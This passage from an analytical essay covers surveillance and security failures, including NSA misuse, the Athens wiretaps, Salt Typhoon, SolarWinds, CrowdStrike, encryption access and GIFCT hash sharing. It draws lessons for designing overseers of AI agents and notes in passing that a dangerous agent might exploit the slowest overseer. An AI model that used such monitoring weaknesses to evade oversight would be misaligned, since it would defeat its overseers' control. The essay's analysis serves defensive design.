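Staff elsewhere in the agency did intentionally misuse its interception systems. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told the Senate about 12 confirmed cases since 2003. Several involved staff spying on partners or former partners. One man looked up six email addresses belonging to an ex-girlfriend on his first day with access. The total is small for an agency with tens of thousands of staff, but it covers only confirmed cases, and some came to light because the person confessed, so the real number could be much higher. Tighter access controls and better logs might have prevented some of these searches, but giving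 so many analysts access would still have carried some risk of misuse.

### Self-censorship after the leaks

People may also change their behaviour because they think somebody could be watching. The board expected the phone-records programme to discourage journalists' sources, whistleblowers and members of controversial groups from making calls. These effects are hard to measure because there is no record of the calls people decided not to make.

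In *Chilling Effects*, Penney measured something similar by comparing visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when the news about NSA surveillance broke. Reading these articles is legal, but a reader might worry about how it would look. Traffic should have roughly followed its earlier trend if the news had made no difference, but it fell sharply, by nearly 30% according to a 2016 summary, also titled *Chilling Effects*, from Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow. Penney also found that the longer-term trend worsened.

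An article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016) suggests another possible explanation, that months of stories about the NSA may have distracted people from terrorism. Distraction alone would not explain Penney's finding that traffic fell further for the topics that people in a survey had rated as especially sensitive. But the study used total page views, which don't show who stopped reading or why.

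It's also uncertain how long such effects last. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* describes earlier research that found a similar dip in Google searches that lasted only a few months. Perhaps people forgot about the surveillance, or decided it was unlikely to affect them. The longer decline that Penney found could mean that Wikipedia readers were more cautious, or that interest in those subjects was fading for other reasons.

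Both studies concern people's reactions to news about surveillance, so a secret programme might have no such effect until somebody exposes it. This is a poor argument for secrecy, because the public can't object to a programme it doesn't know about. If an AI company monitors conversations, telling users is honest, but some of them may then avoid asking about an illness or an extremist group.

### Surveillance without a large staff

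The Stasi had too few staff to review everything East Germans did and wrote. If reviewing one person's day had taken ten minutes, reviewing all 16.4 million East Germans would have taken 2.7 million hours a day. That would have required about 340,000 people working eight-hour shifts without a day off, nearly four times the Stasi's full-time staff.

An AI model could do this reading for much less. If each person's day came to 5,000 tokens, the model would process 82 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $82,000 a day, or about $30 million a year. The NSA's successor programme, which produced 15 reports, cost about $25 million a year. The $30 million estimate excludes the cost of collecting the data, but phones and computers already produce much of what the Stasi needed informers to find out.

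Ball, a journalist who worked on the Snowden reporting, argues that the NSA's ambition to "collect it all" exceeded its ability to analyse what it collected. He makes a similar point about London, where cameras are everywhere but hardly anyone watches the recordings. In his article the philosopher Seth Lazar says that people still enjoy their liberties "solely on the basis of the good fortune of incompetence". That overlooks the courts and laws that also restrain governments, but it fairly describes what protected most people in the NSA's database from closer attention.

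Ball also imagines the FBI using hundreds of AI personas to join protesters' private chat groups and report what the protesters say. This would automate the work of the Stasi's informers. Ball argues that all the necessary technology already exists.

Much less is known about what intelligence agencies are doing. In November 2026 Privacy International's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* examined the British agencies, which are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Their directors have said publicly that they use AI to analyse very large amounts of data. The campaign group thinks the agencies probably also use AI to map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets, but infers this partly from what police forces and foreign agencies do.

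The NSA said that it did not search its phone records for suspicious patterns, and every search had to begin with a particular number or other search term. Privacy International warns that agencies may now use data to predict threats instead of investigating known ones, and compares this to replacing spearfishing with trawling. An AI system could not only speed up searches but also look for suspicious behaviour in everybody's records at once. Like the monitors for AI agents, it would also raise false alarms.

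Needing a large staff also made surveillance harder to keep secret and easier to obstruct. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, the Stasi officer in charge of passport control at a crossing in the Berlin Wall, faced a growing crowd without clear orders and had the gate opened. In the United States, a single contractor revealed a programme that the government had kept secret for years. Such people are rare, and the great majority of the Stasi's employees did their jobs for decades, but a state that relies on 91,000 people for surveillance has to worry that any of them might expose or obstruct it.

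A government that used AI to do the reading would need far fewer people who knew what it was looking for. It would still need engineers to run the system and police to make arrests, and any of them could refuse. An AI company can also refuse to supply a model for mass surveillance, as Anthropic did, though governments can pressure companies. Developers might also train models to refuse such work. But an agency with its own copy of a model could retrain it to comply, which is much easier than replacing the Stasi's 91,000 employees.

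## Wiretapping systems and security software that became points of failure

For about seven months in 2004 and 2005, somebody tapped the mobile phones of Greek prime minister Kostas Karamanlis, his wife, several of his ministers and dozens of other people. The phone company, Vodafone Greece, already had software that could copy a customer's calls for the police. The eavesdroppers took over that software, so they didn't have to tamper with anyone's handset.

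### The phone taps in Athens

In most countries, phone companies must tap a customer's calls when a court orders it. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, explains how this works on the Ericsson equipment that Vodafone Greece used. A program in the switches, the computers that connect calls, copies the customer's conversations to a police line. Staff enter each court order into a separate management program, which keeps its own list. An auditor can compare the orders with the taps that are running, and a tap without an order is a sign of abuse.

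Vodafone Greece received the copying program in a software upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the management program, which was optional. Its network could therefore tap phones, but nobody could run the comparison. Shortly before the Athens Olympics in August 2004, intruders installed software on the switches. The software started taps directly, sent the copied calls to the intruders' own mobile phones and hid itself from Vodafone's engineers.

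In January 2005, the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate the failures, and Ericsson found the hidden program and a list of tapped numbers. Vodafone's chief executive had technicians remove the program almost at once, which probably warned the eavesdroppers before anyone could trace their phones.

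Evidence also disappeared during the investigation. Vodafone wiped access logs when it upgraded two servers and destroyed visitor books when their normal six-month retention period ended. Greece's communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million. In 2015 the Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a man who had worked at the US embassy, but the case remains unresolved.

*A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (Spinellis, 2007) notes that the security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin both saw the Vodafone wiretapping as evidence that built-in tapping functions are attractive targets. Bellovin also stressed logging and procedures, which Vodafone had badly neglected. The case is strong evidence against a tapping system that nobody can audit and weaker evidence against one with a working audit, though intruders this skilled might have been able to falsify the list of wiretap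 orders too.

Combining more records might have exposed the taps sooner. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest that a statistical analysis of the call logs could have revealed a link between calls on the tapped phones and calls to the intruders' phones. Merging the call records with billing data could have provided more clues, but different parts of the company held the two. Vodafone already used this kind of analysis to study its customers' habits for marketing.

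### Salt Typhoon

The hacking group Salt Typhoon reached far more people. US officials say it works for the Chinese government. Chinese officials call the allegations disinformation, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

News of the group's intrusion into US phone and internet companies broke in September 2024. That November, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records from several companies. They had also compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information covered by court-ordered law-enforcement requests. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reported that the hackers had breached at least nine US companies and reached the systems that handle wiretap requests.

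US phone companies have such systems because a 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), requires them to be able to carry out court-ordered taps. The systems can reveal whom the government is watching, so a foreign intelligence service with access to them could learn which of its spies the FBI had discovered.

However, the wiretap systems don't seem to have been the hackers' way in. In its draft order *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the FCC, which regulates US communications, found that the group had exploited publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses". A senior FBI official said the wiretap systems were only one of several targets, Nextgov/FCW reported in *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The hackers could have stolen the call records even if no phone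 company had been able to tap a call. The wiretap systems gave them more to steal, whereas the hackers in Athens used the tapping software itself to spy.

*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. It is hard to know whether he is right. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the weaknesses in the report for early reconnaissance, but that official and a second one both said the hackers did not use it to break in.

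In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA requires phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful interception. In November, under new leadership, the FCC reversed that ruling, calling it unlawful and ineffective. It chose instead to rely on cooperation with the companies, which had agreed to measures such as fixing known flaws faster. A dissenting statement called the decision "a hope and a dream". The companies must still be able to tap calls, but the FCC no longer interprets CALEA as imposing a general duty to keep intruders out.

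Official estimates of the damage have grown. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* reports that the campaign began by 2019 and affected about 200 US organisations. In February 2026, a senior FBI cyber official said Salt Typhoon still posed a broad threat, according to CyberScoop (2026).

In August, the House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) found that three Chinese state-owned phone companies had kept equipment and connections inside US networks after regulators denied or revoked their licences. The committee argued that this could have helped the hackers persist, but did not claim to have proved that the companies knowingly took part. Chinese experts quoted by Chen (2026), in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*, said the accusations had no factual basis.

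### The FBI's own surveillance records

Hackers have since reached surveillance records held by the government itself. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity in a system that stores records of whom the FBI's surveillance targets communicate with, but not what they say. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that the intruders got in through a third party and that the Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident". Other news organisations reported a suspected link to China, but Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed it.

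The same network helps the FBI manage wiretaps and holds personal information on the subjects of investigations, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). John Fokker, a former Dutch police cybercrime official, told Nextgov/FCW that a foreign government could learn from such data which contacts to drop and which agents to bring home.

In September a criminal group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility for a separate theft of FBI staff data. *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) found that the data identified analysts who work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. In December, *The New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China had most likely used an advanced AI hacking tool to enter sensitive FBI and CIA networks (quoted in Political Wire, *China Hacked Several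 U.S. Agencies*, 2026).

An overseer of AI agents would build up a similar list of suspects. If someone stole the list of flagged accounts, the people behind those accounts would learn which ones to abandon. Innocent people on the list could also be harmed if the wrongful flags became public.

### The debate over exceptional access

IBM's *FBI, CISA issue warning for cross Apple-Android texting* reports that after Salt Typhoon, a CISA official advised Americans to avoid sending messages in plain text. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. This stops hackers inside the phone network from reading messages, but it also stops police with a court order. Governments have therefore long sought "exceptional access", a way to read encrypted data when the law permits it.

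In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let investigators decrypt them. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that neither could decrypt a call alone. The chip attached a field to each call that identified which key investigators needed. Blaze showed in 1994 that a user could forge this field. The check that protected it was 16 bits long, with only $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible values, so a computer could try fake fields until one passed. A criminal who knew this could have used the chip's strong encryption without giving investigators access, while the government would still have held the keys to ordinary users' calls. The government later abandoned the chip.

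When the idea returned, 15 computer scientists and security experts made three main technical objections to it in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). First, some systems use a new key for each conversation and then delete it, so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Exceptional access would require someone to keep a key that still works. Second, access features make software more complicated, and complicated software has more unnoticed flaws. Third, whoever holds the keys becomes a target for attackers.

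Abelson and colleagues also asked who would govern such a system. A company that gives the United States access will find it hard to refuse China or Russia, and a messaging app with users in 100 countries could receive orders from 100 governments.

Law-enforcement bodies reply that people are also harmed when police lack access. Courts have long been able to authorise home searches and phone taps, and police argue that encryption puts evidence of murder, terrorism and child abuse beyond the reach of any warrant. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said in 2014 that the bureau wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules rather than a secret back door. The FBI now favours "responsibly managed encryption", its term for encryption that lets the provider produce readable data in response to a court order. In 2024 European police chiefs said they did not accept that countries must choose between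 privacy and public safety.

Police are right that the benefit might justify an added security risk, but they have not always measured that benefit well. The FBI said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had greatly overcounted. As with the NSA's list of "success stories", the error became known only after officials had used the figure in public debate.

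Some engineers think well-guarded access is possible. In 2018, Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed a scheme for opening locked phones. Each phone would encrypt its own passcode with a key belonging to the manufacturer and store the result. Police who had the phone and a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it with a private key kept in a vault. Opening the phone this way would also permanently freeze its contents, so nobody could secretly open a phone and then return it to use.

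Ozzie pointed out that manufacturers already protect keys of similar value, the ones that sign software updates. Critics answered that a company signs updates fairly rarely, whereas police around the world might make thousands of requests a week, and every extra person who handles the vault adds a risk. However, a thief with the manufacturer's key would still have to get hold of each phone, so the theft could not lead to a breach on the scale of Salt Typhoon.

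The same year, two officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested instead that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's chat, which would avoid a central store of keys. But the app would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation, and an intruder who took over the feature could join conversations too, much as the Athens eavesdroppers did.

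AI agents differ from encrypted messages because their deployers can usually read their records already, so guarding that access matters more than building it in. Ozzie's physical safeguard also has no obvious equivalent for agents. Their logs are normally on a company's servers, and someone who breaks in can copy a million users' logs without touching any user's device.

### SolarWinds and CrowdStrike

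Security software can also give intruders a way in. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion that let an organisation monitor its servers and network equipment from one place. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers were inside the company's systems by September 2019. In February 2020 they began adding a back door to Orion as SolarWinds built it. The company then signed the altered updates as genuine and sent them to its customers.

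As many as 18,000 customers installed the updates. The hackers exploited only a small share of them, which the White House counted as nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Orion was a good target because a program that monitors a whole network needs access to most of it. The security company FireEye discovered the back door in December 2020, about nine months after the first altered update, while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools.

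Comparing an installed copy of Orion with SolarWinds' approved version would not have revealed the back door, because the approved version contained it too. If someone tampered with an automated monitor for AI agents in the same way, read-only access would limit the damage, because the intruder could read the monitor's data but couldn't use the monitor to change or stop anything.

The CrowdStrike failure involved no intruder. CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for signs of attack on customers' computers. To monitor as much as possible, it runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update to the data Falcon uses to detect attacks, after a bug in an automated check let the update through.

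CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many were at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

A staged release would have prevented most of the crashes. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and waited, it might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive such updates. But waiting leaves most customers unprotected against a new attack for longer, so security companies prefer to update everyone at once.

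An overseer that could stop every AI agent would face the same choice. Suppose it sent out a new rule to block a dangerous kind of payment, but the rule mistakenly matched all payments. Agents that pay wages, order medicines and settle bills would all stop at once. If several overseers each wrote their own rules, one mistake would stop only some of the agents, though a truly dangerous agent might find the overseer that was slowest to act.

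### One store or ten

Dividing records among several stores does not necessarily reduce the average number stolen. Suppose one company holds a million records and has a 2% chance each year of having them all stolen. On average, it loses 20,000 records a year. If ten companies instead hold 100,000 records each, and each has its own 2% chance of losing them all, each loses an average of 2,000 a year, for the same total of 20,000.

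The difference is in how the losses arrive. If the ten risks are independent, the chance that at least one store suffers a breach in a given year is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.183$$

| In a given year | One store | Ten stores |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 20,000 records | 20,000 records |
| Chance of losing any records | 2% | 18.3% |
| Chance of losing 200,000 or more | 2% | 1.6% |
| Chance of losing 300,000 or more | 2% | 0.09% |
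| Chance of losing all 1,000,000 | 2% | effectively zero |

The ten stores together would have a breach about once every five or six years, and the single store about once every fifty. The single store is better by number of breaches, but society can often recover more easily from several small breaches than from one that exposes everybody, and it can learn from the early ones.

The calculation depends heavily on the stores being breached independently. Salt Typhoon hit at least nine US phone companies in one campaign, and SolarWinds' customers all had the same back door. If half of each store's 2% risk came from software that all ten shared, the chance of losing everything in one year would be about 1%, so dividing the records would only halve the risk of total loss. Since most prominent AI agents rely on the same few models, separate overseers could easily share a weakness too.

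### When pooling increases the average loss

The average loss is the same only if the single store is exactly as hard to break into as each of the ten. Write $p(s)$ for the chance that thieves break into a store that holds a share $s$ of all the records. With $n$ equal stores, the average share lost is

$$n \times p\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}\right) \times \tfrac{1}{n} = p\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}\right)$$

With one store, it is $p(1)$. Pooling therefore increases the average number of stolen records if a big store is more likely to be breached than a small one.

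A pooled store of data may well attract more effort from attackers because it is a larger prize. Suppose an attack costs $1 million and succeeds half the time. If a small store is worth $500,000 to a thief, attacking it would bring in $250,000 on average, which is less than the attack costs. A pooled store worth $5 million would bring in $2.5 million on average, so the attack would be profitable. The FCC's draft order quotes a congressional analysis that lists the value of phone networks' systems and data as one reason hackers target them. Cost matters less to a government that wants one particular person's records, since it would attack even a small store that held them.

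Records can also do more harm when combined than when kept apart. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A security-clearance applicant's file could combine details of their finances, relatives, foreign contacts and past troubles, which a foreign spy would want to know before approaching them.

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose ten services each hold one kind of record about the same people, such as their health, travel or taxes. Count one unit of harm for each kind that a thief obtains, and one more for each pair of kinds that the thief can link. Ten kinds make 45 pairs, so the theft of a single pooled store does 55 units of harm. With a 2% chance of a breach, the average harm each year is

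$$0.02 \times 55 = 1.1$$

If the records are in ten stores, a thief must break into two of them to link a pair, and the average is

$$10 \times 0.02 + 45 \times 0.02^2 = 0.218$$

Pooling makes the average harm about five times as great, though the average number of stolen records stays the same. The exact ratio means little because the units are arbitrary and some pairs of records reveal nothing new. The effect is also much smaller if each store holds complete records on different people, since few people would have records in more than one store. Splitting records by type protects people better than splitting them by customer, but it also makes distributed harm harder to see.

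### The case for one well-defended store

A single store can be better protected than several smaller ones. Ten small organisations might each employ two security specialists, while one organisation with the same total budget could employ 20 and have somebody on watch all night. Salt Typhoon succeeded against phone companies that had known, avoidable weaknesses, which shows that a system divided among several organisations can be badly defended.

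T-Mobile's security staff spent months in 2024 looking for suspicious activity, found Salt Typhoon's hackers early and expelled them by physically cutting a cable at a data centre, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). The company largely avoided the losses that other carriers suffered. This suggests that skilled staff can make a large difference, but it isn't evidence that pooling records helps, because T-Mobile was one of many carriers that each held their own customers' records.

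Suppose that good protection cuts the pooled store's risk to 0.5% a year, while each of ten poorly funded stores has a risk of 4%. The pooled store would then lose an average of 5,000 records a year, against 40,000 for the ten. It would also do less harm in the model that counts linked pairs, with an average of 0.275 units against 0.472. Pooling would be worse in that model only if the pooled store's annual risk exceeded about 0.86%, so it must be nearly five times as safe as each small store to make up for what a thief could learn by linking the records.

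Some organisations may achieve that, but nobody can easily verify it in advance. A store with a 0.86% annual risk would suffer a breach about once in 116 years, so ten years without one would be weak evidence that it was safe enough. The FBI has a large budget and strong reasons for secrecy, yet it has suffered intrusions, in one case through a third party. More funding also wouldn't protect a store against a court order or a change of government, and its own staff would remain a risk.

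An overseer can reduce the possible loss, however many stores it uses, by deleting agents' activity logs sooner. If it deletes them after six months instead of twelve, a thief will find about half as much. The overseer should keep access records, which show who has viewed the logs, for longer and in a place those people can't alter. In Athens, Vodafone kept the logs that might have shown the intruders installing their software for only five days, because it needed the space for billing data.

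## Shared blocklists among online platforms

In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, and other platforms had to deal with it too. They needed only a hash, or fingerprint, of the video to recognise it, not Facebook's user records. Several platforms already exchanged hashes through a shared database, which let them pool some evidence while each kept its own users' data.

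### How hash matching works

The shared database belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit. The kind of hash that protects logs and model files can find exact copies of a video but would miss a cropped copy. The database also accepts perceptual hashes, which stay similar when two pictures look similar.

One perceptual hash, PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, shrinks a picture to a small grey image and measures 256 patterns of light and dark in it. It records a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others. To compare two pictures, a computer counts the places where their codes differ:

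$$d(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{256} |a_i - b_i|$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the digits in place $i$ of the two codes. For example, the eight-digit codes 10110010 and 10010011 differ in two places. Facebook suggested counting two full codes as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer places. A higher limit would catch more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures that look similar.

GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes how members use the shared database. Suppose Platform A finds an execution video. It calculates the video's hash, labels it and adds it to the database if the video meets GIFCT's criteria. When someone uploads a copy to Platform B, B calculates the upload's hash, finds the match and sends the video to a human reviewer. B then applies its own rules, because a new database entry doesn't automatically remove content from other members' services.

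The database doesn't record who posted or watched the video, which limits what companies learn about each other's users. A thief who copied the database would also learn very little about anyone. Each platform still has to examine what its own users upload in order to fingerprint it.

A shared blocklist finds only copies of material that somebody has already judged harmful. Members share those judgments but not the raw evidence behind them. This works for a video that is objectionable wherever it appears, but it would not reveal distributed harm, in which no single company has seen anything worth reporting.

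### The terrorism database and its owners

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube launched the database in December 2016 and GIFCT itself in June 2017, according to GIFCT's *Fighting Terror with Tech*. They acted partly under pressure from European legislators, who, as Douek (2020) recounts in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, had threatened new laws after terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels. Some executives had been reluctant to create the database, and one technology officer predicted that once governments heard of it, "they would all come knocking".

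GIFCT's *FAQs* respond to this worry by saying that only member companies can use the database. Governments and civil-society groups have seats on an advisory committee, but the companies make the final decisions. GIFCT's *Governance* lists Meta, Microsoft and YouTube as the founding companies on its board, with Discord and Twitch elected to join them for 2026. Member companies also fund the organisation, and Meta managed the database until GIFCT's own staff took over in 2022.

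GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. Anthropic joined that year, but GIFCT does not list it among the members that use the database or are preparing to use it. X, formerly Twitter, left to focus on its own safety work. The Jerusalem Post, citing *The Sunday Times*, had earlier reported that some members thought X's seat on the board was damaging the group's credibility.

The database held about 2.4 million hashes, representing roughly 329,000 distinct images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. One video can account for many hashes because people post altered copies of it.

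At first, GIFCT members could add only images and videos from groups on a UN sanctions list covering al-Qaeda and ISIS. After the Christchurch attack, GIFCT also accepted attackers' footage of their own violence, whether or not the attackers belonged to a listed group. The Christchurch label alone now covers more than 90,000 hashes. After a 2021 review, GIFCT added attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda documents and links to prohibited material.

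Each change had good reasons. A list limited to al-Qaeda and ISIS would have missed the Christchurch killer, a white supremacist, and critics had complained that it placed most of the burden of wrongful removals on Muslims. Just Security noted a UN expert's concern that governments often choose names for sanctions lists on political grounds. But the new criteria require more judgement. About three quarters of the database's behaviour labels are now for "glorification of terrorist acts", and people can reasonably disagree about whether a particular song, flag or funeral video glorifies terrorism.

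### What an outsider can check

Anyone can read GIFCT's criteria and see how many hashes have each label, but outsiders can't look up an entry, find out which company added it or test whether a particular news photograph is on the list. A public lookup service would let journalists and researchers find mistakes, though it would also let terrorists check whether a new edit of a video would get through.

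The features that protect users' privacy also make the list hard to audit, even for someone with full access. Nobody can practically turn a hash back into the original picture, and GIFCT does not store the originals. Member companies delete their own copies when their retention periods end, but GIFCT (2025) describes removing the hash at that point as optional. If the hash stays, nobody can check whether the company was right to add it.

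Members can comment on whether they agree with an entry's label. By the end of 2025 they had done so for only about 2% of the hashes, and they mostly agreed. This is some evidence that the labels are accurate, but members chose which entries to comment on, so the 2% may not be typical. If 1% of the 408,000 distinct items were listed by mistake, that would be about 4,000 pictures, videos and texts.

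GIFCT has let some outsiders advise on its database. In 2024, researchers from START, a US centre for the study of terrorism, led a working group that recommended ways to make the database more accurate and transparent. An earlier human-rights assessment had asked for measures of how members use it, and GIFCT (2022) listed that idea for further discussion. The hash-sharing figures for 2025 still don't include how many uploads matched or how many of the matches members removed. Without those numbers, outsiders can't compare how much terrorist material the database stops with how much legitimate material it takes down.

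### Content cartels

Douek, a legal scholar, uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms work together to remove material or people without adequate oversight. A mistake that would once have affected one service can now spread to many. Users may also struggle to have it corrected, because the company that removed a post may not be the one that made the mistake.

In January 2022 Meta removed a cartoon criticising police violence in Colombia, 16 months after a user posted it on Facebook, because it matched a picture in the company's internal bank of banned content. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that 215 people appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% of them won. Yet the picture stayed in the bank, so Meta kept removing new copies. If a picture like that were in a shared database, users might have to win appeals at a dozen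 companies, and none of those companies could be sure of fixing the original entry.

Hash matching is prone to this kind of error because it ignores context. In its comment on the cartoon case, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, explained why the method works better for images of child sexual abuse (CDT, 2022). Sharing those images is illegal almost everywhere, whatever the reason, but a journalist or human-rights group may have a good reason to post a terrorist video. YouTube has deleted more than 100,000 videos from the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of abuses in Syria's war.

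Even lists of child-abuse images can cause unexpected damage. In 2008, according to Douek, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation added the cover of an old rock album to its list. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users could no longer edit Wikipedia at all. Today human assessors at the foundation look at every image and a separate team checks their work, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. GIFCT relies mainly on the company that submits the hash for such checks.

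GIFCT's answer to the cartel argument is that each member makes its own decision. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully members review their matches. Suppose one platform lists a harmless picture by mistake, and users post it on $n$ platforms in total. If a reviewer at each of the others has a chance $r$ of noticing the mistake, the average number of platforms that remove the picture is

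$$1 + (n-1)(1-r)$$

If one of 20 platforms adds an item to a shared blocklist by mistake, and reviewers at the other 19 catch nine in ten such mistakes, an average of 2.9 platforms will remove the item. If the other 19 remove every match without review, all 20 will remove it.

Platforms that are least able to find prohibited content themselves often most need a shared blocklist. YouTube had spent more than $100 million on its system for detecting copyright violations, while JustPaste.it, a site for sharing text and pictures, was run by one man in Poland when ISIS supporters began using it to spread propaganda. He couldn't read Arabic well enough to moderate the posts, and one option was to ban Arabic. Joining the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) and using its shared blocklist gave him a less drastic way to find the propaganda. Douek uses the case to show that cooperation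 can protect speech as well as threaten it.

The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* points out that small platforms have less capacity to review the material behind a shared signal and catch errors. Their right to decide independently may therefore not mean much in practice. It would help more if the company that submitted a hash had to keep the original for as long as the hash remained in the database, and if a successful appeal on any platform sent the entry back to that company for review. Neither change would require members to share users' data.

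Douek thinks platforms should still cooperate. When Telegram expelled ISIS accounts, they moved to a smaller service called Riot, and when Riot expelled them too, they moved to an even smaller one called TamTam. Platforms acting alone would mostly push such accounts from one service to another. But she objects that companies tend to build these shared systems in a hurry after a crisis and leave independent oversight for later.

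### A father's photographs

A shared list works only for known pictures, so companies also use AI to look for new ones. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, so he took some on his Android phone, which backed them up to Google. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered. Two days after taking the pictures, the father lost access to his Google account.

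*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Hill, *The New York Times*, 2022) describes a father whose photos were flagged by Google's software as possible child abuse. Google reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes such reports to the police. US law requires companies to report apparent child-abuse images that they find. The police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and photos, and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator could not reach him because his phone number and email address both belonged to the account that Google had closed.

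Google refused to restore the account even after the police had cleared him. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. Hill found another father, in Houston, with a very similar story.

Hash matching would not have flagged these photographs, because nobody had seen them before. The case is better evidence of what happens after a false alarm. The father knew which company had accused him and had a medical record and a police report in his favour, but his appeal still failed. Someone excluded from several services because of a shared report would have less information and evidence to support an appeal.

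Google made more than 600,000 reports to the centre in 2021, and some of them helped find children who were being abused. Two documented errors aren't enough to calculate an error rate, and only Google had the data to do so.

### Scanning on people's own devices

Platforms can match hashes only if they can see what people send. End-to-end encryption prevents this, so some companies and governments have proposed doing the matching on the user's phone, before encryption.

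Apple announced the best-known plan in August 2021. An iPhone would compare each photo with a list of known child-abuse images before uploading it to iCloud, Apple's online storage. Apple would learn nothing about the results until about 30 photos in an account had matched. Staff would then review those photos and report the user if the matches were real.

The threshold protected well against accidental false matches. Apple reported three in a test on 100 million photos. At that rate, someone with 20,000 photos would average 0.0006 false matches, so an innocent person would almost never reach the threshold of 30 by chance. The threshold protected less well against people trying to cause false matches. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the hashing program from Apple's software and made unrelated pictures that produced the same hash. Apple said it had a second, secret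 hash on its servers to catch such pictures.

*Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2021) raised a more basic objection, that nothing in the technology limits the list to child abuse material. A government could demand that a company add a protest leaflet to the list, and users would be unable to tell. Scanning on the device also makes it possible to search private files that their owner has never sent to anyone, and it gives criminals a copy of the detector to practise evading.

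To address the first objection, Apple had planned to use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries. This would have made it harder for one government to add an image secretly, but that government could still have passed a law requiring a different list. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

Some experts still defend device scanning. In 2022, the two GCHQ officials who had suggested silently adding investigators to chats wrote that they saw no reason why companies couldn't scan devices safely in many situations. They were right that refusing to scan also does harm, since abusers can then exchange known images on an encrypted service unnoticed. The disagreement is largely about whether the limits on the list would survive political pressure.

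The EU has been debating whether to make scanning compulsory. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services, including encrypted ones, to scan for child-abuse material. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages and to limit orders to people or groups under suspicion. In November 2025, the member governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position, but they wanted to let companies keep scanning voluntarily and asked the Commission to reconsider compulsory scanning later. Parliament and the governments then had to negotiate a final text.

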